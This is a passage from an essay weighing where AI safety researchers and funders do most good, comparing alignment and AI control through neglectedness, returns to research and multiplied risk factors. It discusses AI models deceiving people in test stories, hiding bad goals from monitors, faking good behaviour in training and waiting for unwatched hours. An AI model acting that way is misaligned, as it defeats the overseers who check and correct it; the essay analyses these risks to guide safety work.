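| 1 | 4.5 | 45 | 165 alignment, 55 control |
| 2 | 20 | about 2,100 | 139 alignment, 81 control |

Two people who agree that alignment is three times as valuable as control could therefore give opposite advice. If *k* = 0.5, control's 40 people are already too many, but if *k* = 2, control should have twice as many.

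The column for 500 and 11 people counts everyone in post-training but, for control, only the staff of organisations with a control label. This is a bad comparison because it includes the big AI companies for post-training and leaves them out for control, but such mismatches are easy to make. Counting control more broadly, by adding safeguards and chain-of-thought monitoring, would give it at least 115 to 250 people and cut the threshold from 4.5 to 1.6 or even 0.7.

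A wider count also changes the work being valued. If control includes every filter that stops customers from getting weapon instructions, its *w* should include the good those filters do. 80,000 Hours recommends assessing scale and neglectedness together for this reason. Many of the more extreme thresholds come from valuing a broad field but counting the staff of a narrow one.

Even with matching definitions, the number of people working on control is uncertain. Arb Research puts it between 5 and 50. On a logarithmic curve, the value of one more recruit is roughly proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is the current headcount. If 5 and 50 were equally likely, the average of 1/*x* would be 0.11, as in a field of about nine people. Using the midpoint of 27.5 would therefore understate the recruit's expected value. The same error arises whenever an uncertain headcount is replaced by its average.

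80,000 Hours scores each factor on a scale where two points mean a tenfold difference, so that scores can be added. The gap between 180 and 40 people is 1.3 points on this scale, and the gap between 500 and 11 is 3.3. 80,000 Hours says a total difference of 3 or less between two problems "looks more like a close call", and it is reasonably confident in the ranking only when the difference reaches 4. By that test, the headcounts aren't enough to choose between alignment and control.

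Part of the argument still holds for anyone who accepts the figures of 180 and 40. On every curve in the table, control is the better addition if you think alignment is less than twice as valuable as control, and alignment is better if you think it is 25 times as valuable. Most of the disagreement about neglectedness matters only for people whose estimates fall between those two values.

A large grant to a control organisation isn't necessarily a reason for researchers to go elsewhere. A reply to *Against neglectedness* suggested measuring effort as the square root of funding multiplied by the square root of staff. On a logarithmic curve, extra funding then doesn't change the value of the next researcher, because the benefit of better equipment exactly offsets the effect of greater crowding. With *k* = 0.5, tripling the funding makes the next researcher about a third more valuable.

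### Where the curves come from

Cotton-Barratt argues for the logarithm by considering a field with many separate problems. Some take a week and others decades, and the hard ones aren't consistently worth more than the easy ones. If about as many problems need 10 to 100 days of work as need 100 to 1,000, each tenfold increase in effort brings similar benefits.

One of his examples has 100 problems of equal value. The easiest takes 1 unit of work, and each of the others takes 5% more than the one before. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved 40 after 125 units of work, 53 after 250, 66 after 500, 80 after 1,000 and 94 after 2,000, so each doubling of work adds 13 or 14 solved problems.

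Researchers usually can't tell in advance which problems are easy. In the same example, if they divide their time equally among all the unsolved problems, returns fall by a factor of only 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000 units, rather than the factor of 2 expected from the logarithmic approximation. Cotton-Barratt suspects this happens because the model is small and runs out of problems, whereas researchers in real fields tend to find new questions as the field grows. He also warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field. It also doesn't suit a field where one discovery is worth more than all the others combined.

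Other mixtures of opportunities give other curves. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* considers a funder who always takes the best remaining opportunity, when better opportunities are rarer according to a power law. The marginal value is then *w*/*x*ᵏ, where *k* depends on how quickly opportunities get rarer as they get better. If the funder starts accepting projects down to half as good as the worst it now supports, the total it can spend doubles when *k* = 1, quadruples when *k* = 0.5, and grows by only 41% when *k* = 2.

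People who know a field could use this to estimate *k*. For control, they could list the projects researchers would do next and see how far down the list the quality halves. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, used *k* = 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends charities. With that value, the threshold between alignment and control would be 1.8. But for grantmaking in general, Coefficient Giving has tended to assume logarithmic returns.

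### Do returns to research diminish?

A good deal of evidence fits logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources for science grow exponentially. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, because the logarithm of something that grows exponentially rises at a constant rate. Cotton-Barratt points out that US regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate despite rapidly growing research budgets, though diminishing returns may not fully explain the drug trend.

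He also cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number of contributors. In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total, but in young fields the relationship was closer to a square root, which corresponds to *k* = 0.5. Alignment and control are both young, so this is some reason to prefer a threshold of about 2 to one of 4.5, though the number of first-rate contributors may be a poor measure of progress.

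The best-known study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), reported that doubling computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. It found the same pattern in a range of industries, products and firms. According to a figure quoted in *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), research effort across the economy must double every 13 years to offset the difficulty of finding new ideas.

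But this finding is about growth rates. A doubling adds far more transistors to a chip today than it did in 1971. If a chip has a million times as many transistors, and a doubling takes 18 times as many researchers, each researcher adds over 50,000 times as many transistors as before. Corn is a less extreme example. American yields rose from around 100 bushels per acre in 1980 to around 150 in 2008, while research effort stayed roughly the same. Growth slowed from 1.5% to 1% a year, so by Bloom and colleagues' measure ideas became harder to find, even though yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* on an earlier version of the study also questions why growth rates should be the benchmark.

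*Estimating Idea Production* (2024) sets out a model that helps to separate the issues:

(1/*A*) d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *A*^(−*β*) *I*^*λ*

*A* is the level of technology, *I* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The left-hand side is the growth rate. *β* measures how much harder growth becomes as technology improves, and *λ* measures the effect of more people working at the same time. If a steady number of researchers produces steady absolute gains, as with corn, then *β* = 1.

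The argument about Bloom and colleagues is mostly about *β*, but judging whether a field has too many people this year requires *λ*. In this model, progress this year is proportional to *I*^*λ*, so the next researcher adds an amount proportional to 1/*I*^(1−*λ*). This is our earlier curve with *k* = 1 − *λ*, so any positive *λ* gives a *k* below 1 and therefore a threshold below 4.5. This assumes that each unit of progress is worth the same. If early progress in AI control prevents most of the danger, the true *k* is higher.

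More recent evidence on research is more encouraging. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reports a study of American firms' patents over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input have been rising, and the percentage increase in patents from a given percentage increase in research has been steady or rising. But a patent isn't a fixed quantity of knowledge, and firms can learn to file more of them. Returns can also still diminish within any one year. If 10% more research brings 5% more patents, the extra research is less productive than the average, even if the ratio was the same 45 years ago.

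Studies of research funding compare institutions or laboratories instead of years. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) describes a study of American institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the National Institutes of Health. Those that received more had lower scientific productivity, measured by publications and citations. Comparing institutions is closer to the question a funder faces, but big institutions may do more of the expensive kinds of research, which could also explain the difference.

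Graphs of returns can mislead too. In 2017 the NIH planned to limit how many grants one scientist could hold, and defended the plan with graphs that had logarithmic scales on both axes. Calling Bullshit pointed out that a curve can flatten on such a graph even when returns are rising. Suppose that funding of 1, 2 and 4 produces output of 1, 8 and 32. On logarithmic scales the curve flattens, because the first doubling of funding multiplies output by eight and the second only by four. On ordinary scales it gets steeper, because the second unit of funding adds 7 units of output and the next two add an average of 12 each.

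### When the next person does more than the last

The first people on a new problem may achieve very little. *A cause can be too neglected* gives the example of fish used as bait, a cause almost nobody worked on. Newcomers have no experts to learn from, so they have to start an organisation staffed by beginners. They also have to persuade donors who have never heard of the problem to care about it. A small grant might run out before they finish this work, while a grant ten times as large could cover it and do some good. For this reason, one commenter suggested that neglectedness should depend on the size of the investment.

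Some tasks also need a minimum number of people. For example, an AI company might want someone on duty at all times to review suspicious actions by its models. A week has 168 hours, so this takes at least five people working 40 hours each. Four would leave some hours uncovered, and a model trying to cause harm could wait for those hours. The fifth recruit might therefore be worth more than the first four put together.

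The value of lobbying for a law can depend on a single vote. If a bill to require safety tests needs 51 votes in a chamber of 100, it fails with 50 supporters just as it does with 40. Lobbyists don't know the final count in advance, so each added supporter raises the bill's chance of passing a little, but returns still don't diminish from the start. If they expect 44 votes and are typically wrong by about three, one more supporter has roughly a 2% chance of deciding the result. If they expect 50, the chance is about 13%. The less popular bill is more neglected, but the next lobbyist would do less good working on it. *Neglectedness is overrated* makes a similar point about protests and political movements, where each new supporter can attract others.

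When returns increase with scale, dividing resources evenly can be the worst choice. If *x* people on either of two levers produce *x*² units of good, 20 people on one lever produce 400 units, while ten on each produce 200 in total. Always choosing the lever with the highest marginal value also fails, because someone who considers one recruit at a time will never see a reason to start on a lever that produces nothing with its first five people.

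*Against neglectedness* extends this to whole problems. It describes "clustered value problems", such as eliminating an infectious disease or getting friendly AI right, where almost all the good comes when the last piece is in place. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every hour contributes equally, so early work has no advantage over later work.

The best answer to this is that we rarely know how much work is needed. Suppose a solution is as likely to take between 100 and 200 person-years as between 200 and 400, or between 400 and 800. Each doubling of effort then adds the same chance of success, so the chance of success follows a logarithmic curve again, even though the good arrives all at once. A commenter on *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* called the logarithm an ignorance prior, meaning what we should assume when we know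 little. Knowing more about a problem can change that assumption. Nobody would have expected a second $1 million to solve the problem of making Covid vaccines and delivering them to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might well have solved it.

80,000 Hours thinks rising returns are more common inside organisations than across whole problem areas. Returns don't seem to be rising for AI control as a field, which already has research groups, published methods and a major grant. They may still be rising at a particular company where nobody works on control. The employer could therefore matter more than the field for somebody choosing a job.

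### How much do problems differ in tractability?

So far the example has taken alignment's value relative to control as given. That value depends partly on tractability, which is usually the hardest factor to score. The comparison would be easier if tractability hardly varied.

*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* argues that tractability doesn't vary much between problems. Suppose that doubling the effort on a typical problem solves 10% of it. If progress follows a logarithmic curve, a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the effort, to solve the same 10%. Few problems that people seriously consider are that hard, because 1,000 times the resources would usually solve much more than 10%. A single doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the typical one, and such problems are rare too. Most problems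 should therefore lie within a factor of ten of the typical one in either direction.

The essay allows for exceptions. Clearing a heap of rubbish takes about the same effort per load until it is gone, so returns don't diminish. Other problems may be impossible to solve or, like teleportation, have no plan of attack. Commenters added cases that have more to do with money. One had looked into adaptation to extreme heat and found no organisations to fund, so a larger budget could not have been spent.

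*Against neglectedness* raises two further sources of variation, the size of the problem and the abilities of the people working on it. Bigger problems should run out of easy work more slowly, so a large workforce may be a sign of how much there is to do. Building good global governance, for example, takes far more work than eliminating a single parasite. A few researchers account for much of the progress in most fields, and someone who is brilliant at one kind of work may be mediocre at another. In reply, a member of 80,000 Hours' staff pointed out that its framework already allows personal fit to make a hundredfold difference. If returns are logarithmic and alignment has 180 people while control has 40, a researcher who would be five times as productive in alignment should work there, even if the two fields are equally valuable.

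Global health receives about $300 billion a year and work on factory farming less than $100 million, a gap so large that even a hundredfold difference in tractability would be unlikely to reverse their order. Alignment and control differ in size by only a factor of 4.5, so a fairly ordinary difference in tractability could outweigh it. Alignment may also be one of the exceptions to the hundredfold range. A commenter pointed out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no promising way to attack the core of the problem. If that is still true, another researcher might achieve very little on alignment, however few people were already working on it.

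## Why are some levers neglected, and does the reason matter?

AI control may have few people working on it because most researchers have never seriously considered it, or because many considered it and chose something better. The next researcher has much more reason to join if others have overlooked the field than if they have rejected it, so the reason for neglect matters, sometimes more than the headcount. Work that AI companies avoid because it isn't profitable is often a good opportunity for everyone else, but work that well-informed people have tried and given up usually isn't.

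### What other people's choices reveal

Suppose all funders wanted the same things, knew all the facts and always put the next dollar where it did the most good. If an extra dollar did more good in control than in alignment, they would move money to control until the difference disappeared. The next dollar would then do equal good in every field that received any money. It would do less good in fields that received none, which is why nobody funded them. A donor would therefore gain nothing by choosing a field because it was small, and would do less good by choosing one because it had no funding.

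Real funders know less than this and disagree more, but they don't choose at random either. To cover the cases in between, we can take the logarithmic curve and split a field's constant *w* into the merit we know about, *m*, and the merit we don't, *u*. A field with *x* people then does

(*m* + *u*) ln *x*

units of good, and the next person adds (*m* + *u*)/*x*. Our estimates of merit may be right on average, so that *u* averages zero across all fields. But if other people know things that we don't, they will tend to go where *u* is high. A small field is then some evidence that its *u* is negative.

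Suppose alignment and control look equally good to us, with *m* = 110 for each, and have 180 and 40 people. If those people chose at random, the next person adds 0.61 to alignment and 2.75 to control, which is 4.5 times as much. If they chose with full knowledge, the true merits must be 180 and 40, and the next person adds exactly 1 to either. If the truth is halfway between, the merits are 145 and 75, and the next person adds 0.81 to alignment and 1.88 to control. Control is still the better choice, but by a factor of 2.3. (The logarithm breaks down for empty fields, so the point about those needs a curve on which the first person does a limited amount of good.)

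Defenders of the neglectedness rule reply that we should apply it only to fields of similar importance and tractability. That works if we judge importance and tractability at least as well as everyone else does. If we don't, and two fields look equally good to us but one has far fewer people, the gap is a reason to doubt our judgement. Anyone who scores fields on importance, tractability and neglectedness should then lower the smaller field's score for tractability or importance. When 80,000 Hours published scores for various problems, the tractability scores hardly varied, so neglectedness had a lot of influence over the ranking.

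It's unclear how closely AI safety resembles the world of well-informed funders. Many people in the field know each other, read the same forums and want roughly the same things, so we should be able to learn something from their choices. But most of the charitable money comes from Coefficient Giving, so the grants mostly reflect one organisation's judgement. Its mistakes are less likely to cancel out than those of many independent donors.

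The most useful advice from the model is to look for fields that are small for reasons other than their merit. If you care about people who will live 200 years from now and most donors don't, fields that mainly help those people will be short of money because of a difference in values, which is not evidence of a low *u*. This kind of neglect works as it does in the random case, where control kept its full advantage of 4.5. So looking directly for the cause of neglect can be better than ranking fields by size.

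### What three AI companies published

AI companies are a good place to look for such causes, since we know roughly what they want. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. They took papers from the companies' websites, and from a preprint server if the title contained certain safety terms and the first author worked at one of the three. Each paper had to be about developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or help with large-scale misuse. (These figures come from the corrected version of September 2024. A coding error had left some papers out of the original.)

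They sorted the papers into nine categories, one per paper, and added two more for research that nobody at the companies had published. They also asked how each kind of work might help a company's reputation, help it satisfy regulators or make its products more useful. They described these incentives in words, which the table condenses:

| Category | Papers | Companies' incentives | Forecast of company effort |
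|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Strong: more helpful, less offensive products | No large fall |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | Mixed: helps hiring and model design, but could speed up regulation | No large fall |
| Robustness | 10 | Strong: makes AI fit for high-stakes uses | No large fall |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Strong: satisfies regulators and supports claims of safety | No large fall |
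| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Weak: could make agents less useful | Some rise |
| Honest AI | 3 | Strong: more reliable answers | Some rise |
| Safety by design | 2 | Weak: a long way from any product | Little rise |
| Unlearning | 2 | Moderate: removes private data and dangerous knowledge | Some rise |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | Negative: could bring bad publicity, regulation and lawsuits | Little rise |
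| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Mixed: useful, but blame for failures is unclear | Little rise |
| AI control | 0 | Weak, but nothing against it | Some rise |

Robustness here means behaving acceptably on unusual inputs, including attacks. Model organisms are AI systems that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour, much as biologists study mice.

The top four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers, and companies have a commercial or regulatory reason to work on each. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots far more pleasant to use. Even within research on human feedback, Delaney and colleagues expected companies to prefer methods they could use soon over speculative ones such as debate. The two categories closest to limiting capabilities, safety by design and unlearning, have four papers in total.

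Commercial incentives don't perfectly match the paper counts. An AI that tells the truth would be easier to sell, yet there were only three papers on honesty, compared with 19 on interpretability, which has less direct commercial value. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers (12 of 17, in a tally that seems to predate the correction), which may reflect its history and values more than any incentive that companies share. Nobody scored the incentives, so we can't calculate how well they predicted the counts.

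The counts are rough too. After Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the study on LessWrong, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied that it had missed about half of the team's output. Conmy listed three missing papers and two blog posts as substantial as the Anthropic updates that the study had counted as papers. Conmy also thought the human feedback category was so broad that it included almost any post-training paper that mentioned aligning something. Oscar Delaney answered that neither search method had found the missing papers, and that adding them by hand would treat companies inconsistently. The study had counted the Anthropic updates because it followed each company's website on what to call a paper.

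The companies' research has changed since July 2024. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up AI control if outsiders showed it was promising, and by late 2025 both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had teams working on it. Their forecast for model organisms looks too low, at least for Anthropic, which they had said might be an exception. A 2026 project on Anthropic's alignment blog used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 bad tendencies, such as flattery or secret political loyalties, and not to admit it. Honesty research has also continued. In another 2026 project, Anthropic got openly available models to lie in 12 settings and then trained the same models to report whether they had lied.

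### Which reasons suggest an opportunity?

Neglect is probably most promising when it comes from a lack of commercial value. A company that studies model organisms may find evidence that its own products are dangerous, and a court could later hold that knowledge against it. This gives the company a good reason to avoid the work, but the reason doesn't apply to a charity or a government. Similarly, a company has little to gain from making an agent less inclined to seek power if the agent also becomes worse at managing a supply chain. The exception is work that lacks commercial value because nobody would use the result, as may be true of AI systems that can't act as agents.

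When companies neglect a field, it also doesn't mean that everyone does. The three companies published two papers on safety by design, but ARIA has a large programme on one version of it, guaranteed-safe AI. A donor who looked only at the companies would think the field much more neglected than it is.

A lever can also be neglected because work on it is hard to publish. University researchers need papers, and interpretability suits them because they can do much of it on small models and few people object to publishing the results. Work that takes years to produce a paper, or never produces one, will attract fewer academics even if it is more valuable. Neglect for this reason suggests an opportunity for people who don't need papers.

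But a field with few published papers may not be small. Companies have reason to keep robustness research secret, because it could help attackers get round their defences. They may also hide safety research that makes models more capable, since competitors could use it. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought robustness was even less neglected than its ten papers implied. Before treating a shortage of papers as an opportunity, it's worth asking people at the companies whether they are already doing the work.

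Some research needs access to the most advanced models, which most academics don't have. Few outsiders do this research because they lack access, so their small number is little evidence about its merit. Only company staff and bodies with access agreements, such as the UK AI Security Institute, can take it up. It might also make sense for a funder to pay for access, or for a researcher to take a job at a company. Outsiders could fall further behind, because company researchers can also use unreleased models as assistants.

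A shortage of mentors can keep a good field small for years, because newcomers who can't find a supervisor go elsewhere. But it also reduces what the next newcomer can achieve. If an experienced researcher can supervise three beginners who would otherwise make little progress, adding that researcher would help the field far more than adding a fourth beginner. So this kind of neglect is a good reason for senior people to move into the field, or for a funder to pay them to teach, but a weaker reason for students to join.

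Funders' tastes are the hardest reason to judge, because they may rest on good information. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long one of the main supporters of theoretical work on agents, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic about getting results in time. The people there knew the subject well and wanted it to succeed, so their departure is evidence against it. It would be much weaker evidence if a funder avoided the subject because nobody on its staff understood the mathematics. A researcher whose proposal is rejected can sometimes find out whether the decision was well informed by asking the funder why. If the funder gives a reason that the researcher had already considered and can answer, the rejection shouldn't count for much.

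### Work that companies would do anyway

Suppose an outside team spends a year finding a better way to train models, and a company would have found the same method six months later. The team has only brought the method forward by six months, though that may still be valuable. Companies can also respond to outside work by doing less of their own. If they assign one fewer person to alignment for every two outsiders who join, those two outsiders add only one person to the field. With 180 people on alignment, 40 on control, and no such response in control, alignment would have to be nine times as valuable as control to be the better choice, compared with 4.5 times if companies didn't cut back.

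The LessWrong contributor who made the July 2026 headcount estimates also proposed a target of about eight people working on alignment for each one on control. A commenter objected that work AI companies are doing anyway should be heavily discounted. The contributor agreed and admitted leaving this out. The 8:1 target covered everyone, including company staff, so if companies had 16 people on alignment for each one on control, people outside them should put a larger share into control.

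To see how much larger, suppose there are 153 researchers inside the companies and 153 outside, all equally productive. (That number makes everything come out whole.)

| | Alignment | Control | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 144 | 9 | 16:1 |
| Target for everyone | 272 | 34 | 8:1 |
| Left for outsiders | 128 | 25 | about 5:1 |

The contributor answered 4:1, or "technically" 5.3:1. The second figure is right if the two groups have equal numbers of people working on alignment, rather than equal numbers in total. At 4:1, the overall ratio would be about 6.7:1, so outsiders would overshoot.

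The 16:1 ratio was only an example, and nobody has measured the real figure. The right split for outsiders also depends on how many researchers the companies have. If the companies had twice as many as everyone else, outsiders should have about 3.6 people working on alignment for each one working on control. Outsiders should all work on control only if the companies had 17 times as many researchers. So if 8:1 is the right overall target, even a strong tilt towards alignment inside the companies wouldn't justify telling everyone else to stop working on it.

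Outside work can also attract company effort instead of replacing it. If a nonprofit researcher shows that a neglected safeguard works and two companies each hire someone to develop it, the field gains three people instead of one. Delaney and colleagues thought this might happen with control. The companies' control teams are consistent with that, although the companies might have started them anyway.

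Outsiders can do useful work on safety evaluations however much the companies do. A company that writes its own tests has a reason to make them easy to pass. Paying an independent tester only partly solves this, because testers may worry that being strict will lose them business. A second set of tests from a government or charity is therefore more valuable than you would expect from the number of people already working on evaluations.

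Companies may soon be able to take over some kinds of research much faster. Anthropic has had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. On deception, the agents' best method improved the safety scores more than ideas from experienced researchers did, and it still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Outsiders will find it hard to compete on problems like these, where a computer can score each attempt and the company has plenty of computing power. They may contribute more on problems that nobody yet has a good way to score.

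### A deliberate search for neglected ideas

AE Studio, a software consultancy with more than 160 staff, deliberately pursues neglected approaches. It began with brain-computer interfaces, hoping they would make people clever enough to solve alignment, among other things. It turned to working on alignment directly when it came to expect that advanced AI would arrive before such devices. AE Studio thinks that talent and money are concentrated on a few agreed research agendas while most possible ones are unexplored, so it tries many different ideas, or takes "many shots on goal". Its consulting profits have helped pay for this work, so it depends less on funders' tastes than most research groups do.

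The argument comes with some simple arithmetic. Suppose there are 100 neglected approaches, each with a 1% chance of being crucial. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is crucial is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

and with 1,000 approaches it is over 99%. One group can't try that many, though. The original plan listed ten ideas, which would give about 10%.

The chances probably aren't independent either. Suppose there is a 50% chance that some common obstacle defeats every approach, for instance that nothing we learn from today's models applies to much more capable ones. Otherwise, each approach has a 2% chance of being crucial, so its overall chance is still 1%. The probability that at least one of 100 is crucial falls from 63% to 43%, and no number of approaches can raise it above 50%. The same arithmetic favours trying many popular approaches. To prefer neglected ones,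 we need some reason to think that each one's chance is close to 1% rather than 0.1%.

The plan suggested two reasons why its first idea, copying the mechanisms that make people kind to each other, may be neglected. Alignment researchers mostly come from mathematics and computer science and don't follow research on the brain, and some wrongly think the idea requires AI to work like a brain. Neither reason has anything to do with whether the idea would work. The plan also included designs with proofs of safety, and granted that these might compete badly with ordinary AI, which is a reason for neglect that has much more to do with merit.

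The first idea led to self-other overlap training. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one, the model plans to steal something and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a burglar called Bob has the plan, and the model has to suggest a room to him. They then trained each model to produce more similar activations for the two prompts at one of its layers. They hoped that a model that treats others more as it treats itself would deceive them less.

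In the test, the model's goal is to steal the more expensive of two objects. Bob also wants it and asks which room it is in. Before training, a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) sent Bob to the wrong room 74% of the time, and models with 27 billion and 78 billion did so every time. After training, the rates were 17%, 9% and 3%. Simply asking the models to be honest made almost no difference. At least 95% of the time, the trained models could still identify where Bob believed an object was, so they still distinguished themselves from Bob.

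The method carried over unevenly to other stories. In one about a treasure hunt, the two larger models stopped deceiving Bob altogether, but the smallest still did so 99.7% of the time. In one about escaping from a locked room, the smallest model's rate of deception fell from 99% to 59%. The larger models' better results are encouraging, but these are all short stories in which somebody wants to find something, so they are weak evidence about an agent that might hide a long-term plan from its developers. One admirer of the method also worried that, if pushed too far, it could lead an AI to make itself a sandwich when you asked for one.

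The strongest result so far concerns capabilities rather than goals. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with small removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. When a model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the model does so only some of the time. The developer can later remove the module from the version released to the public and keep it in the version for a vaccine laboratory.

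In a test with children's stories, the model scored 0.99 on a topic whose module stayed in, which means it did about as well as an ordinary model trained on everything. On a topic whose module had been removed, it scored 0.61, the level the ordinary model had reached after 61% of its training. A separate model that had never seen that topic scored 0.65, so removing the module worked about as well as leaving out the data. Serving five kinds of user this way took a fifth of the cost of training five separate models. The approach also worked on real scientific papers and in models of up to 5 billion parameters, which is still small. The missing knowledge was hard to restore with limited further training, but a more determined attacker could probably recover some of it.

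*The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, an entry in Arb Research's 2025 survey, estimates that the programme has the equivalent of 15 full-time staff. It lists the self-other overlap paper and two others with little direct bearing on power-seeking, one on the mechanics of language models and one on models that report having experiences. The survey's first version listed papers and a critique that apparently didn't exist, which suggests that the programme had received little attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known pessimist about AI, called AE Studio's work "not obviously stupid", according to AE Studio.

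AE Studio's criticism of the field is partly right but exaggerated. It has complained that the vast majority of resources go into things like evaluations and demonstrations of bad behaviour, which won't by themselves produce a way to align superintelligent AI. In Arb Research's survey, evaluations and attempts to provoke bad behaviour make up a large share, but only 183 of about 800 links, or 23%. AE Studio also says that fewer than one in ten alignment researchers expect today's methods to solve the problem before AI reaches human level. If so, many of them may be working on those methods for other reasons, such as jobs and grants. But they may also think the methods are better than the alternatives, even if they doubt they will be enough.

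The policy is in some tension with itself. AE Studio looks for kinds of alignment that also make models more capable, because it expects these to survive as AI improves. But companies have the most reason to develop these kinds themselves, so a good idea is unlikely to stay neglected for long. Outsiders can still do a lot of good by finding it early and showing that it works. The removable modules may already no longer be neglected, since two of the paper's 11 authors work at Anthropic.

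## How does the value of one lever depend on the others?

Suppose one team could cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 20% to 4% by improving systems' goals, and another could do the same by improving the safeguards around them. Either team working alone would reduce the risk by 16 percentage points, but together they couldn't reduce it by 32, because it was only 20% to begin with. This kind of catastrophe requires several things to go wrong at once, so preventing one of them leaves less risk for the other levers to reduce.

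### Multiplying the levers

A simple model multiplies three chances, one for each lever:

risk = chance of bad goals × chance of enough capability × chance that safeguards fail

Suppose an AI system has a 0.5 chance of having bad goals, a 0.8 chance of having enough capability to cause a catastrophe if nothing stops it, and a 0.5 chance that safeguards fail. Multiplying these invented values gives a risk of 0.20. Better safeguards, with a 0.4 chance of failing, would lower the risk by 0.04, to 0.16. If alignment researchers had already reduced the chance of bad goals to 0.1, the risk would start at 0.04, and the same improvement in safeguards would lower it by only 0.008.

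Success in alignment makes every lever less valuable, including further alignment work, so it doesn't make control a worse choice than alignment. The better safeguards remove a fifth of the remaining risk in both cases. Cutting the chance of bad goals by another fifth, from 0.1 to 0.08, would lower the risk by the same amount as the safeguards, 0.008. The drop in value matters more to a donor choosing between AI safety and another cause, such as pandemic prevention.

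All these values are made up, and real ones would be hard to get. As *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) points out, nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

### Failures with a common cause

The last factor should be the chance that safeguards fail against a capable system with bad goals, which may be much higher than their failure rate in ordinary tests. A system whose bad goals survived training may be good at hiding them, and so also at fooling monitors. If safeguards fail half the time in tests but 80% of the time against such systems, the risk is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 rather than 0.20.

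The same problem arises within a single lever. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety methods that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten methods fail together in one case in 10 billion. If the failures have the same cause, they all fail in one case in ten, so using ten methods is no safer than using one.

Dung and Mai compared seven alignment methods with seven conditions that might make them fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that learns early in training to fake good behaviour. Three cheap methods (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one) share five of the seven weaknesses, so a company that uses all three is less safe than it looks. Debate and methods that edit a model's internal representations share only one weakness,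 which is that both need good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore suggest that researchers should often prefer a method that fails for different reasons from the others, even if it is more likely to fail.

Their ratings are tentative judgements and are not always consistent. In their table, they rate one method as free of problems with deception and collusion, but in the text they suggest it may be prone to both. They left out monitoring and governance, but thought these were promising additions because they work so differently from the methods they rated.

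Developers can create a common cause of failure by reusing the same tests. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) describes a plan to train a model, check it for signs of bad goals, and retrain it whenever a check finds any. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, and the checks catch 90% of misaligned ones. In 100 attempts, about ten aligned models and nine misaligned ones would pass. A developer who retrains until a model passes therefore has a 47% chance of getting a misaligned one. Anthropic proposes using many different checks. It thinks that a handful of attempts could be too many with only two or three checks, but that an excellent full set might remain reliable over thousands of attempts.

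### Thresholds and ceilings

The product model treats every improvement to a safeguard as useful, but some safeguards do little until they are nearly complete, like the round-the-clock watch that needs at least five people. Others stop working as AI improves. Control research isn't meant to work on much more powerful systems, according to *The Case Against AI Control Research*, and Anthropic expects its own plan to start failing once systems reason much better than people. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute and identified more than 20 ways oversight could get worse (*Loss of Oversight*, 2026). For example, models now do much of their reasoning in text that people can read, but future models may not. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that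 make monitoring possible were weakening in the institute's tests, some faster than they had expected.

This makes limits on capability more valuable than they appear when the other factors are held fixed. Suppose more capable systems raise the second factor from 0.8 to 1 and also raise the chance that safeguards fail from 0.5 to 0.9. The risk rises from 0.20 to 0.45. If only the second factor changed, the risk would rise to 0.25. Holding capabilities back therefore avoids an increase of 0.25, five times the 0.05 found by changing the second factor alone.

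### How the levers help each other

In *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, Mark Xu, who works on the Alignment Research Center's theoretical agenda, compares an AI company to a hedge fund that worries its employees will steal its data and start a rival. The fund could interview people carefully and make the office a fun place to work, but if it also let everyone take the trading strategies home on a USB stick, other funds would think it was run by idiots. Xu argues that the fund should both check whether people want to betray it and make betrayal harder. This is a good argument for doing some of both, though not necessarily in equal amounts, since a fund can need a lot of careful hiring and only a few guards.

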